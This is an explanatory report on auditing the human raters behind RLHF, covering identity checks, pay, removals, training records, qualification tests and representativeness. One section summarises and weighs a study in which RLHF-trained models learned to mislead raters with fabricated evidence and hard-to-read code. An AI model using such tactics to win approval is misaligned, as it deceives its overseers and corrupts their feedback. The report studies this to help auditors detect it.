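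An outsider cannot use the paper to trace a ranking to one of the 40 contractors or to confirm that the person who took the test is the one who later did the rating. The paper also doesn't show how the model would have turned out if OpenAI had hired the candidates it rejected. An internal auditor could investigate that question by having some rejected candidates rate a sample of the same outputs.

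### How many applied, passed and left

Counts of applicants at each stage show whether the screening described in the earlier records affected who was selected. A test that nearly everyone passed had little effect. If the pass rate jumped in one week, the answers may have leaked, or the vendor may have lowered the pass mark to staff a project. Missing counts suggest that the vendor did not track its selection or did not want to disclose it.

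Companies can easily inflate their headcounts. Kenyans.co.ke, reporting on an investigation by the journalism organisation Africa Uncensored, says companies used worker numbers to help win contracts. One company had up to 10,000 registered members, many of whom did hardly any work. A Kenyan worker who had trained recruits said there were more than 100 trainers in the country, each with a target of 100 new recruits a week.

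An auditor should weight every statistic about the rater pool by the number of ratings each person supplied. A vendor might truthfully say that 40% of its registered raters have medical degrees, even though those people supplied only 2% of the ratings on medical questions.

The pool of raters also changes when people leave. Nearly all of the more than 30 workers interviewed for the 凤凰网 report said that demands rose, deadlines shortened and pay fell as a project went on, and that Mercor replaced those who could not keep up. The raters at the end may therefore be quicker, or more desperate for money, than those who passed the original screening. The file should give each person's start and end dates so the auditor can tell who was working when a given batch was made.

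### Pay terms and conflicts of interest

Pay terms affect how carefully raters work, because a fixed sum per task rewards speed. They also affect who applies. According to AFP (2025), the sociologist Antonio Casilli found that data labellers are generally aged between 18 and 30 and that most live in low-wage countries. AFP adds that pay is normally much higher in America and Europe. Without a vendor's pay terms for each country and period, the auditor can't tell which raters had the most reason to rush or to rent an account.

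An advertised rate is weak evidence of what people earned. Katya, who worked for Mercor, was later paid $8 an hour less than on a similar earlier project, and had to finish harder tasks in the same time. Time records can also understate how long people worked. Another Mercor worker, Chris, switched off the monitoring software while reading instructions and when he ran over the time limit, because he feared being removed for slowness. An auditor who calculated his speed from the payroll would think he had read too quickly. Auditors should compare payment records with the timestamps on the ratings and with a few confidential interviews.

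A conflict-of-interest declaration is meant to identify raters who have a motive for malicious or biased rating, most obviously those who work for a competitor of the company whose model they are judging. Raters can hide such a conflict, and many couldn't declare it if they wanted to, because data companies conceal the client's name and contracts forbid workers who discover it from telling even their colleagues. A form on which every rater has ticked "no conflict" is therefore almost no evidence that conflicts are absent. The vendor knows both the client and each rater's employment history, so it should compare them, and the auditor can repeat the comparison on a sample.

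The vendor can have its own conflict of interest. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*), and Scale AI's reported customers include several of Meta's competitors. This is a reason to ask who at the vendor can see a client's instructions or change its ratings, though it isn't evidence of tampering.

### Removals and their reasons

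The removals log is the best record of past trouble with careless and malicious raters. For each case, it should give the date, the reason, the evidence, the person who decided and the result of any appeal. It should also record what happened to the rater's earlier ratings, because removing a rater does not remove their ratings from the data. If the log for a pool of thousands of raters is empty, probably nobody checked for cheating.

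A vendor can enter a false reason for a rater's departure. It might record fraud as "project ended" so that the client doesn't ask for its money back, or invent a breach to avoid paying the rater. Kenyan workers told CBS News that Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, invented breaches to avoid paying them. One said it closed accounts the day before payday, supposedly for policy violations. The company replied that it had paid for all work done within its guidelines.

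The auditor can test this claim by checking what share of account closures fell on the day before payday. If the vendor pays weekly and closes accounts without regard to payday, that share should be about one in seven. A much higher share would support the workers, though it could also mean that staff check accounts just before they release the money. Mass closures need to be analyzed separately because they can be unrelated to the quality of anyone's ratings. When Remotasks shut down in Kenya, for example, it locked out all its workers there, regardless of how well they rated.

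A rise in removals is also ambiguous, because it can mean more fraud or better detection. The number of accounts closed can overstate the number of people involved. One man told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

### The dispute over raters' privacy

Repeatedly comparing the worker's face with the account owner's is the check best suited to catching a rented account, but it is also among the most intrusive. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb announced five complaints against Scale AI under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb accuses the company of collecting huge amounts of personal data and forcing workers through "invasive biometric verification" to earn money. None of the regulators had ruled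 when Rijo reported on the complaints the next day.

The complaints concern trackers on workers' devices, including some from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. They also cover repeated identity checks by Persona, a verification company, which allegedly require images of official documents and video of the worker's face. Finally, they cover workers' requests for their own data, which noyb says went unanswered.

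Scale AI told Reuters that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate", according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The company said that it discloses its practices and requires consent, and that it uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately.

*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Outlier's notice on screen monitoring expressly does not rely on consent under the GDPR. In the notice, Scale AI relies instead on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. Workers may refuse the monitoring, but then they cannot do paid work on projects that require it.

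The three parts are not equally important to an audit. Advertising trackers probably don't help establish who a rater is, so a ruling against them would matter little to an auditor. A ruling against repeated face checks could remove the main evidence that the account's owner is doing the work. Answering workers' data requests would help auditors, because raters could then give them copies of their own files to compare with the vendor's.

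Retention rules limit what an auditor can recheck. According to Popular AI, Outlier's policies allow it to keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last interaction and screen video for 90 days. The company deletes ordinary screen captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. An auditor who arrives a month after the captures were made can examine those kept for an investigation but not those of workers nobody suspected, so the auditor cannot use the captures to estimate how much cheating the company missed.

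### Verifying identity checks without seeing identities

An auditor doesn't need a rater's name. The auditor needs to know that a real check took place, that one person does not hold several accounts, and that the person who passed is the person who rates. A workable procedure would be:

1. The vendor gives each rater a random code and uses it in both the recruitment file and the label log. The list that links codes to names stays with the vendor.
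2. The auditor, and never the vendor, draws a random sample of ratings from the developer's copy of the data and notes the codes attached to them. Sampling ratings gives busy accounts more weight than idle ones.
3. The verification company answers fixed questions about each code directly to the auditor: whether the person passed, on what date, with a document from which country, and whether later face checks matched the first. It sends no names or images.
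4. The verification company runs each document number through a keyed hash, a function that turns the number into a scrambled string with the help of a secret key. The same document always gives the same string, so the auditor can spot duplicates without learning the number. The key matters because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, and without a key a computer could try them all.
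5. For a smaller sample, the verification company requests a face check during a rating session, on the device that is submitting the ratings. The auditor learns only whether the face matched.

The third step guards against a vendor that marks people as verified when they are not, though it would fail if the vendor and the verification company colluded. The fifth step is the most likely to expose a rented account, because an owner in Canada cannot easily appear in front of the renter's laptop in Nairobi. It is also the most intrusive, and the vendor should warn raters about it before they sign up.

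A small random sample can show that most ratings trace back to a properly verified person. If all 60 ratings in a sample do, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the ratings don't. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no failures less than one time in twenty. Lowering the limit to 1% takes a sample of about 300, also with no failures.

Privacy law still applies to records that use random codes. The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* explains that coded data remain personal data if someone could link them back to a person using separately held information. The vendor's list makes that link possible, so the audit needs a lawful basis, a limit on what the auditor receives and a date for deleting it. Proof of expertise is harder to disguise than identity, because a rare speciality combined with a country may identify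 a single person. In such cases, the auditor can ask the verification company to confirm only that the rater meets the developer's stated requirement.

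## What should training and qualification records show?

Training and qualification records should show what the vendor told a rater to do and whether the rater could do it when the work began. They are most useful for identifying incapable raters and ratings that look careless but come from bad instructions, and are little help in identifying saboteurs.

Researchers seldom publish these records. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract what 1,603 papers on language technology disclosed about 2,667 rating and labelling tasks. The papers gave the raters' expertise for 86.5% of tasks, but mentioned training for only 18.7% and released the guidelines for 34.1%. Studies that used people to evaluate models disclosed less than studies that built datasets. Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out that raters may have been trained even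 if a paper doesn't mention it, so an auditor with access should ask for the records before drawing conclusions.

### What to ask for

| Record | What to check |
|---|---|
| Rating instructions | Every version, with its dates and the reason for each change |
| Worked examples | Whether they follow the written rules and cover hard cases |
| Practice rounds | Each rater's answers and the feedback they received |
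| Qualification test | Items, answer key, instruction version, and the score and time for every attempt |
| Retraining | Who retrained after a rule change, when, and what they rated in the meantime |
| Reviewers' notes | Whether each correction follows from a written rule |

Chinese rules require developers to train and examine raters, so in China these records are also evidence of compliance. Auditors could also request internal documents that some developers have. For example, DeepMind introduced a "good instructions" checklist for teams that commission this kind of work, according to Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration*. An auditor could ask for the completed checklist for each project.

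*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the usual training for people who join a project midway. They label a small set of documents, and the team compares their labels with the known answers. If the match is poor, the team retrains them or, preferably, rewrites the guidelines. An auditor should therefore check what happened after a poor practice round. If the vendor dismissed everyone who failed and left the instructions unchanged, it may have removed people for misreading an ambiguous rule.

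Records should keep practice scores separate from test scores. For *WarBias*, a dataset of stereotypes about veterans and displaced people, Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk (2026) planted an error in about one card in ten and told raters immediately whether they had caught it. Raters caught the error in 80% of 109 reviews, but that figure combines what they knew at the start with what they learned from the feedback. An auditor needs a test without feedback to find out whether a rater was ready on the first day.

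Reviewers' notes can work as unofficial instructions. If a reviewer keeps marking down short answers, raters will learn to prefer long ones, whatever the written rules are. Such notes might explain why Scale AI's raters gave stronger verdicts than Translated's on the NVIDIA dataset. Reviewers can also be wrong. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business told the Communications Workers of America that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their work. The worker said managers would rather have people raise their average by doing more tasks than deal with an appeal.

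### How a new rule can look like a change of opinion

Suppose raters compare pairs of correct answers, one longer than the other. Version 1 of the instructions tells them to prefer the more thorough answer, and version 2 the more concise one. The vendor moves half the raters to version 2 on 1 June and the rest on 1 July. They judge 1,000 pairs a month, and the longer answer wins as follows:

| Month | Under version 1 | Under version 2 | All ratings |
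|---|---|---|---|
| May | 700 of 1,000 | none | 70% |
| June | 350 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 55% |
| July | none | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |

The rate was 70% under version 1 and 40% under version 2 in every month. The move from version 1 to version 2 is therefore enough to explain the gradual fall in the last column, which on its own could be mistaken for raters losing their taste for long answers.

The mixture also affects the model. Over the three months the longer answer wins 55% of the time, so a reward model that fits the data would score it higher by

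ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20.

Version 1 ratings alone would give a gap of 0.85 in favour of the longer answer, and version 2 ratings alone would give a gap of 0.41 in favour of the shorter one. From both sets together, the reward model learns a mild preference for length that matches neither version.

Raters on Google's Gemini went through a change of this sort in late 2024. The contractor GlobalLogic had told them to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. Android Authority, relaying a report by TechCrunch, described new rules against skipping such prompts. The Communications Workers of America adds that raters were to judge the parts they understood. After such a change, ratings of medical answers could shift even if every rater kept the same opinions, because people who used to skip those answers would now rate them. The label log should therefore record skipped items as well as the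 version of the instructions in force.

Records should show which guidelines raters worked from, as well as when the developer issued each version, because the guidelines raters saw may differ from those the developer issued. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), an interview study, one expert said that teams frequently revise a client's guidelines and that the guidelines reach annotators "incomplete or altered". The auditor should compare the developer's copy with the vendor's, and both with what appeared on the rater's screen.

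If something else changes at the same time as the guidelines, the guideline version number can't show which change affected the ratings. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), annotators agreed on whether a text was stigmatising 66% of the time overall, but only 39% of the time in the round that introduced a new annotator. The team was also revising its guidelines between rounds, so the new annotator may not fully explain the lower agreement. A rater's own standard can also change. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes an annotator who labelled 5.6% of one set of items "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, and a new rule would produce the same pattern. To separate these causes, an auditor can have the same raters judge a sample of items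 under both versions of the guidelines, with half of the raters starting on each version.

Better instructions can improve ratings considerably. In *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (2025), a new group of PhD students labelled the same items under three successive versions of the instructions. Their agreement beyond chance rose from 0.32 to 0.36 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement. The biggest gain came with the third version, which added worked examples, though familiarity with the items may account for some of it if the same students did all three rounds.

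When a rating rule changes, the cleanest response is to collect the ratings again. Makovska and colleagues discarded the severity ratings they had collected under an earlier wording of the question and collected new ones. That was practical for 120 claims with two ratings each, but would be much harder for 100,000 comparisons. At a minimum, the developer should keep a list of changes like the one in *PrionNER* (2026), a biomedical dataset, which sets early rules beside final ones. For instance, annotators did not label "brain" as an anatomical location at first, but did under the final rule. An auditor also needs the old ratings. The *PrionNER* team had not kept each annotator's original labels for the training data, so it could not compare the annotators with each other.

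### What a short test can tell

Many qualification tests are probably too short to separate good raters from mediocre ones. If the pass mark is 8 out of 10, a rater who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance of passing, but one who is right 70% of the time still has a 38% chance. With 40 items and a pass mark of 32, those chances become 98% and 11%.

The mix of correct and incorrect outputs in a test matters as much as the number of outputs. If seven of ten are correct, a rater who approves everything scores 70%. The auditor should recalculate every score using only the incorrect outputs, because approving a bad answer is the error that a model can learn to exploit.

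### Raters who passed and were still misled

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when screened raters judge a model that has learned to win approval. They used two 7-billion-parameter language models, which are small and old by current standards. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote Python programs.

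For the question-answering task, the researchers hired 45 people through Upwork, a freelancing website. All were native English speakers with experience of reading and question-answering, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Each practised on ten of the model's arguments. The researchers then examined their verdicts and written reasons and removed people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed blindly with the model, which left 35. For programming, the researchers hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and removed 10 for carelessness or cheating, such as submitting work that looked like ChatGPT's.

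The raters then judged outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each output came from the model before or after RLHF. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They never saw the same question twice.

The researchers trained the models on substitutes for human approval, not on these raters' verdicts. For question-answering, they used a reward model fitted either to people's judgments of similar arguments ("task-specific" below) or to general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests.

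| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models were barely more accurate, but raters approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of their outputs. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of individual raters, depending on the setting, so a few gullible raters don't explain the increase. Laziness doesn't explain it either, because raters used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs (558 seconds against 540). Raters reported that the post-RLHF answers contained more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments. The post-RLHF programs were harder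 to read and often passed every test that the raters wrote.

Random guessing gives an error rate of 50%, so the people who had passed the training phase were only 7 to 9 percentage points better than chance on the question-answering task before RLHF, and in one setting they were worse than chance afterwards. The time limit is probably part of the reason. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read. An auditor should check that a qualification test allows the same time per item as the real work, since passing a test without a time limit would be weak evidence of how well someone can rate in three minutes.

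### The dispute over the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and disputed the result. During training, the program cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models did not see the passage at all, and a model trained under these conditions can learn to sound right but not to answer correctly.

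They reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward model. With the original setup, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, much as Wen and colleagues had found. With full passages, a newer model and smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains the failure to learn but not all of the original effect, which seems to depend on details of the setup.

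The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that cutting long inputs is common in training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters lack time to check long documents. The second point fairly describes raters, but it doesn't answer the objection that the model itself usually couldn't see the evidence. On this evidence, the experiment is a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. The programming result is less affected. The cuts there reached about a third of the prompts, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the effect.

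Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part most relevant here, which used human raters. The flaws in training don't invalidate its finding that people who had passed a practice phase approved the later models' wrong outputs far more often, whatever made those models so persuasive. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) offers related evidence, though it is not a replication. Its evaluators tended to treat an answer's density and number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible.

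A passed test is therefore evidence of how well a rater judges a particular kind of output within a particular time limit. If a vendor tested raters in January on one model's answers, their scores may not hold in June for a successor trained to please people like them. The developer should retest raters on the current model's outputs, including answers that are persuasive but wrong. Such answers are hard to find because someone has to establish, without a time limit, that they are wrong.

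### Screening raters for rationality

Some researchers would test people's general reasoning before letting them rate. Alsagheer, Kamal and Kamal (2025), in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave ten people with university degrees a 20-item rationality test and grouped them by score. Each person then marked 25 of GPT-4's answers to other rationality questions as correct or incorrect, and judged the same answers again in a second round. The participants also evaluated 25 questions that GPT-4 had written.

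The researchers calculated two measures. Consistency is the share of verdicts that stayed the same between rounds, and deviation is the share that differed from an expert's:

| Group | Consistency | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher scores | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Lower scores | 0.45 | 0.34 |

These differences are large, but the study is weak evidence. Alsagheer and colleagues don't give the size of either group, and the expert was a single PhD student. Their discussion also refers to "legal experts" and "general population participants", which doesn't match groups formed by test score. The lower group's consistency of 0.45 is also oddly low. Someone who gave the right verdict 66% of the time, independently in each round, would repeat about 55% of their verdicts, and random guessing would repeat 50%. With so few people, the 0.45 may just be noise.

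Unsurprisingly, people who are good at rationality questions are also good at marking answers to them. This supports testing raters on the subject they will judge, but it is very little evidence that a reasoning test would pick better judges of tone, offence or political balance.

Alsagheer and colleagues recommend screening raters in advance and giving reliable ones more weight. They also warn that hiring mostly in low-cost labour markets creates a "monoculture of feedback". These concerns can conflict, because screening can make the pool of raters less diverse. Suppose 500 native and 500 non-native speakers of English apply, and 60% of the native speakers but only 30% of the non-native speakers pass a reasoning test written in English. The non-native share falls from a half to a third. If 40% of native speakers and 70% of non-native speakers would call a certain joke harmful, the share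 who would call it harmful falls from 55% of applicants to 50% of those who passed.

Weighting ratings by test score would have a similar but more gradual effect. It is safer to use the test to decide who rates items with checkable answers, and to let people who fail it still judge taste or offence. In either case, the auditor should ask for pass rates by group.

### Conditions that undermine training

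Good training materials achieve little if raters have no paid time to read them. Of the 160 respondents to the Communications Workers of America survey, 26% said they were not paid for training time, as did 56% of the independent contractors among them. Qualification tests were unpaid for 53% of respondents. One rater said that employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it, to avoid paying for it. Only 15% called their training highly effective, while 36% called it ineffective.

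In the survey, the 87% of respondents counted as "regularly" receiving tasks without adequate training are everyone except the 13% who said this never happened. They include 37% who said it happened "sometimes", meaning at least once a month. The share who said it happened at least once a week was 46%, which is still high.

Many respondents were also unsure what standard they had to meet. Half found the metrics for staying in good standing somewhat unclear, 36% found them very unclear, and only 14% found them completely clear. An AI fact-checker described instructions that went through three or four revisions "back to back". A GlobalLogic worker said raters had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover many of the responses they saw.

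Time limits, which applied to 69% of respondents, add to the problem. A former worker said that on some Outlier projects, a task expired once it passed its maximum time, and the rater earned nothing for it. Under such a rule, a rater who rereads the instructions halfway through a hard task can lose an hour's pay.

The survey can't show how common any of this is. The organisers advertised it on social media and through workers' networks between April and July 2025, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) produced it with the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, and was campaigning at the time for raters at GlobalLogic, one of the respondents' main employers. The sample may also over-represent people who need the work. Data work was the only job for 45% of respondents, while about 8% depended on it as their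 main income in European research described in WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*. The countries and questions differ, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

Some support comes from outside the union. The sociologist Antonio Casilli says in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* that workers mostly train themselves, in their own time and at their own expense.

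An auditor can compare how long raters in a particular pool had the instructions open with how long the instructions take to read. Reading 12,000 words takes about 50 minutes. If most raters had them open for five minutes before their first rating, and the payroll shows no training hours, the vendor's claim to have trained everyone is doubtful. The times alone are weaker evidence, because some raters, like Chris at Mercor, switch off the monitoring software while they read. The auditor could also compare qualification scores from before and after a vendor began to pay for training, using the same test and counting only first attempts.

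## How can an auditor tell whether the raters are representative?

A rater pool can only be representative of a particular population, so an auditor has to decide which population before looking at any demographic figures. This is usually the one the developer claimed the raters represent. A pool that reflects American adults may not reflect the people who use the model, and a developer who claimed to represent one of these groups can't pass the audit with a pool that reflects only the other. If the developer made no claim, the auditor should choose a target population based on the model's intended use and write it down before seeing the figures, because someone who can pick the target afterwards can make almost any pool look representative.

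### Representative of whom?

A country's adults are the easiest target population to check raters against, since a census gives their age, sex, ethnicity and education. They are a suitable target for a model that a public service will offer to everyone. But a sample that matches the census at first may no longer match if some people don't complete the task. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) surveyed 3,187 US residents who matched the adult population on age, sex and ethnicity, then invited them all to a task that involved checking AI suggestions. Only 1,230 (39%) completed it. An auditor therefore needs the demographics of the people who did the rating, not of those the vendor invited.

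For most commercial chatbots, the model's users are probably a better target population than all adults. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of American users, targets AI users because AI use rises with education and falls with age. An auditor can build a similar target by multiplying each group's size by its rate of use. If over-65s are 20% of adults and 25% of them use the model, compared with 50% of everyone else, they make up 11% of its users. This target leaves out anyone who stopped using the model because it served them badly.

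The people affected by an output may never use the model. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, suggest that many women of different backgrounds should rate texts containing slurs against women. No census covers the people affected by an output, so the developer has to define the group and justify the definition.

Experts are the right raters when the answer doesn't depend on who is judging. Pharmacists should check drug doses, for example, and adding a cross-section of adults would mostly add errors. The case for experts is weaker when the question is what counts as offensive or how much risk is acceptable. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, compared the verdicts of Google's trust and safety experts on 350 chatbot conversations with the majority verdicts of a diverse crowd. The verdicts differed on 34% of the conversations, including 30% that the experts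 called unsafe and the crowd called safe. The experts may have seen dangers that the crowd missed, but they also write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have just applied stricter rules. When a single item raises both kinds of question, such as whether a medical answer is correct and whether it is condescending, the developer needs two pools of raters.

### From a headcount to a corrected result

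With the target fixed, the audit has four steps:

1. Obtain the demographic breakdown of the ratings, so that someone who gave 500 ratings counts 500 times.
2. Compare each group's share of the ratings with its share of the target population.
3. Test whether the groups rate the same outputs differently.
4. Estimate how far the result would move if every group had its target share.

The breakdown should cover individual topics as well as the whole dataset. Maurer and colleagues point out that a pool of raters can match a population overall even when many items are rated only by people from the majority. If a group supplies 10% of the ratings and three randomly chosen raters judge each output, about 73% of outputs will have no rater from that group.

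The auditor should also ask for the raters' demographic breakdown before and after the developer removed people for poor work. The 350-conversation part of DICES began with 61 men and 62 women. Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 raters, 23% of the men and 8% of the women, which left 47 men and 57 women. The removals may all have been justified, but they changed whose views the data contained.

Raters usually report their own demographics. Some decline, and others give answers that contradict each other. Maurer and colleagues discarded accounts that had reported conflicting characteristics, because several people might have been using them. Such conflicts in a vendor's files are a reason to check whether accounts have been rented out.

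To find out whether groups differ, the auditor has to compare ratings of the same outputs, or one group may look lenient because it received milder material. The auditor must also allow for the habits of individual raters. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, do this with a model that has the following basic form:

rating = α + a(rater) + c(conversation) + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + error

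Here α is a baseline, a(rater) is one person's general strictness, and c(conversation) is how unsafe raters in general tend to find a conversation. Each x is 1 if the rater belongs to a certain group and 0 otherwise, and its β is the difference between that group and a reference group. Without a(rater), one very strict person's ratings of 350 conversations would count as 350 separate pieces of evidence about that person's age group.

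### A worked example

Suppose people aged 25 to 34 supply half the ratings in a safety evaluation but are only 20% of the model's users. They call 30% of outputs unsafe, while everyone else calls 50% unsafe. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, take a standard formula from survey research, in which a group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the pool. With shares of ratings in place of shares of raters, it gives:

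| Group | Share of ratings | Share of users | Weight | Outputs called unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 to 34 | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 50% |

The raw rate is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 50% = 40%. The reweighted rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 50% = 46%. With two groups, the shift is the mismatch in shares multiplied by the gap in ratings:

(0.2 − 0.5) × (30 − 50) = 6 percentage points.

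The makeup of a rater pool skews the results only if some groups are over- or under-represented and the groups rate differently. An unbalanced pool therefore does no harm on questions where the groups agree, but a slight imbalance can matter where their ratings are far apart.

Reweighting costs precision, because the result now leans heavily on half of the data. Survey statisticians express the cost as an effective number of ratings, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 1,000 ratings, that is

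1,000² ÷ (500 × 0.4² + 500 × 1.6²) = 1,000,000 ÷ 1,360 ≈ 735.

The margin of error grows from about 3.0 points either way to about 3.6. Both figures assume independent ratings, so the true margins would be wider if 20 people gave 50 ratings each.

Eckman and colleagues tested a version of this correction in a simulation. They took real labels for 3,000 tweets and invented two equally common types of rater, one stricter, meaning more likely to call a tweet offensive. They removed half of the stricter type's labels, then corrected the imbalance by duplicating the rest. A classifier trained on the corrected labels predicted the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on a balanced pool. For hate speech, which was rarer, the correction did not help on the full set of tweets. The classifier's yes-or-no accuracy barely changed between pools, so a developer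 who checks only accuracy could miss an unrepresentative pool.

In the simulation, the type of rater fully explained the differences in labels. With real raters, weighting by age removes bias only if age is related to how people rate and both the population figures and the ages raters report are accurate.

### Groups that are missing altogether

Reweighting can't correct for a group that gave no ratings, because it only changes how much existing ratings count. Suppose over-65s are 11% of users and none of them rated anything, while the reweighted rate of "unsafe" ratings for all other users is 46%. The true rate for all users could then be as low as 41%, if over-65s would call nothing unsafe, or as high as 52%, if they would call everything unsafe. An auditor can narrow that range by assuming that over-65s would rate like people in their fifties, but can't use the dataset to confirm that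 assumption.

A group that is nearly absent from the raters is almost as much of a problem as one that is missing entirely. If over-65s supplied 1% of the ratings, each would get a weight of 11, and one person with unusual opinions could noticeably change the result. The remedy in either case is to recruit more raters from that group.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022

OpenAI and Anthropic both published some demographics of their raters in 2022. In OpenAI's figures, about half the raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were aged 25 to 34. These figures came from a voluntary survey with 19 replies (Ouyang et al., 2022), so each person accounts for about five percentage points.

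According to Casper and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its initial pool was 82% white and that the raters it later hired were 68% white. The balance of men and women was closer to that of the US population. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, list 115 raters for Anthropic's public dataset of 169,352 comparisons, an average of nearly 1,500 each.

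About 60% of Americans are white, so the people Anthropic hired were closer to the national figure than its initial pool was. Both companies' percentages are shares of people, not of ratings, so an outsider can't use them to calculate weights or find out whether the groups disagreed. They also don't show who rates current models.

### How much do groups differ?

Aroyo and colleagues designed the DICES dataset to measure differences between groups of raters. One part has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each of the 104 American raters left after the removals judged all 350. They answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" counted as a judgment that it was unsafe. The other part has 990 conversations, each rated by 60 to 70 people in India and the United States.

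Homan and colleagues analysed both parts together, with 252 raters. In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot plays along in a cheerful tone. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, and it isn't typical. Across the whole dataset, race alone had no clear effect once they held gender, age and education constant.

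Combinations of characteristics mattered more than single ones. Homan and colleagues estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, whereas South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem. An auditor who tests race and gender separately could miss both patterns. But the pool had only 24 raters in the category "Asian", men and women together, so the estimate for East Asian women rests on very few people.

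Comparisons between groups are more reliable when each group has the same number of raters. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which collected safety ratings of AI-generated images, recruited 23 to 25 people from each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. A pool like this is good for measuring differences between groups, but its unweighted average doesn't represent any country's population, because small groups count as much as large ones.

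Studies of general preference have found differences too. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 models and score the responses. One small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of this may be chance, since the rankings also varied a good deal between random samples of 100 people.

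*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) used a much larger sample of 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant talked to two unnamed models at once and chose between them, and the researchers weighted the results to census figures. A model's rank among the 28 tested differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places within an age group, 1.5 within a political group and 1.3 within an ethnic group. Another Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

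Many of the lower-ranked models were nearly tied, so small errors could easily reorder them, but this should affect the political and ethnic rankings about as much as the age rankings. Another possible explanation, that older and younger people asked about different things, is harder to rule out because participants chose their own topics. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that demographics matter.

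Raters with diverse preferences can't show their differences if the outputs they compare are all alike. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using nationally representative samples. Participants chose between four responses to each everyday prompt. The researchers had prepared three of the responses to express different values, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone who is grieving. People's preferences varied widely within each country, but the responses of the 21 models that the researchers tested did not. The models' English responses matched only 41% of people's preferences.

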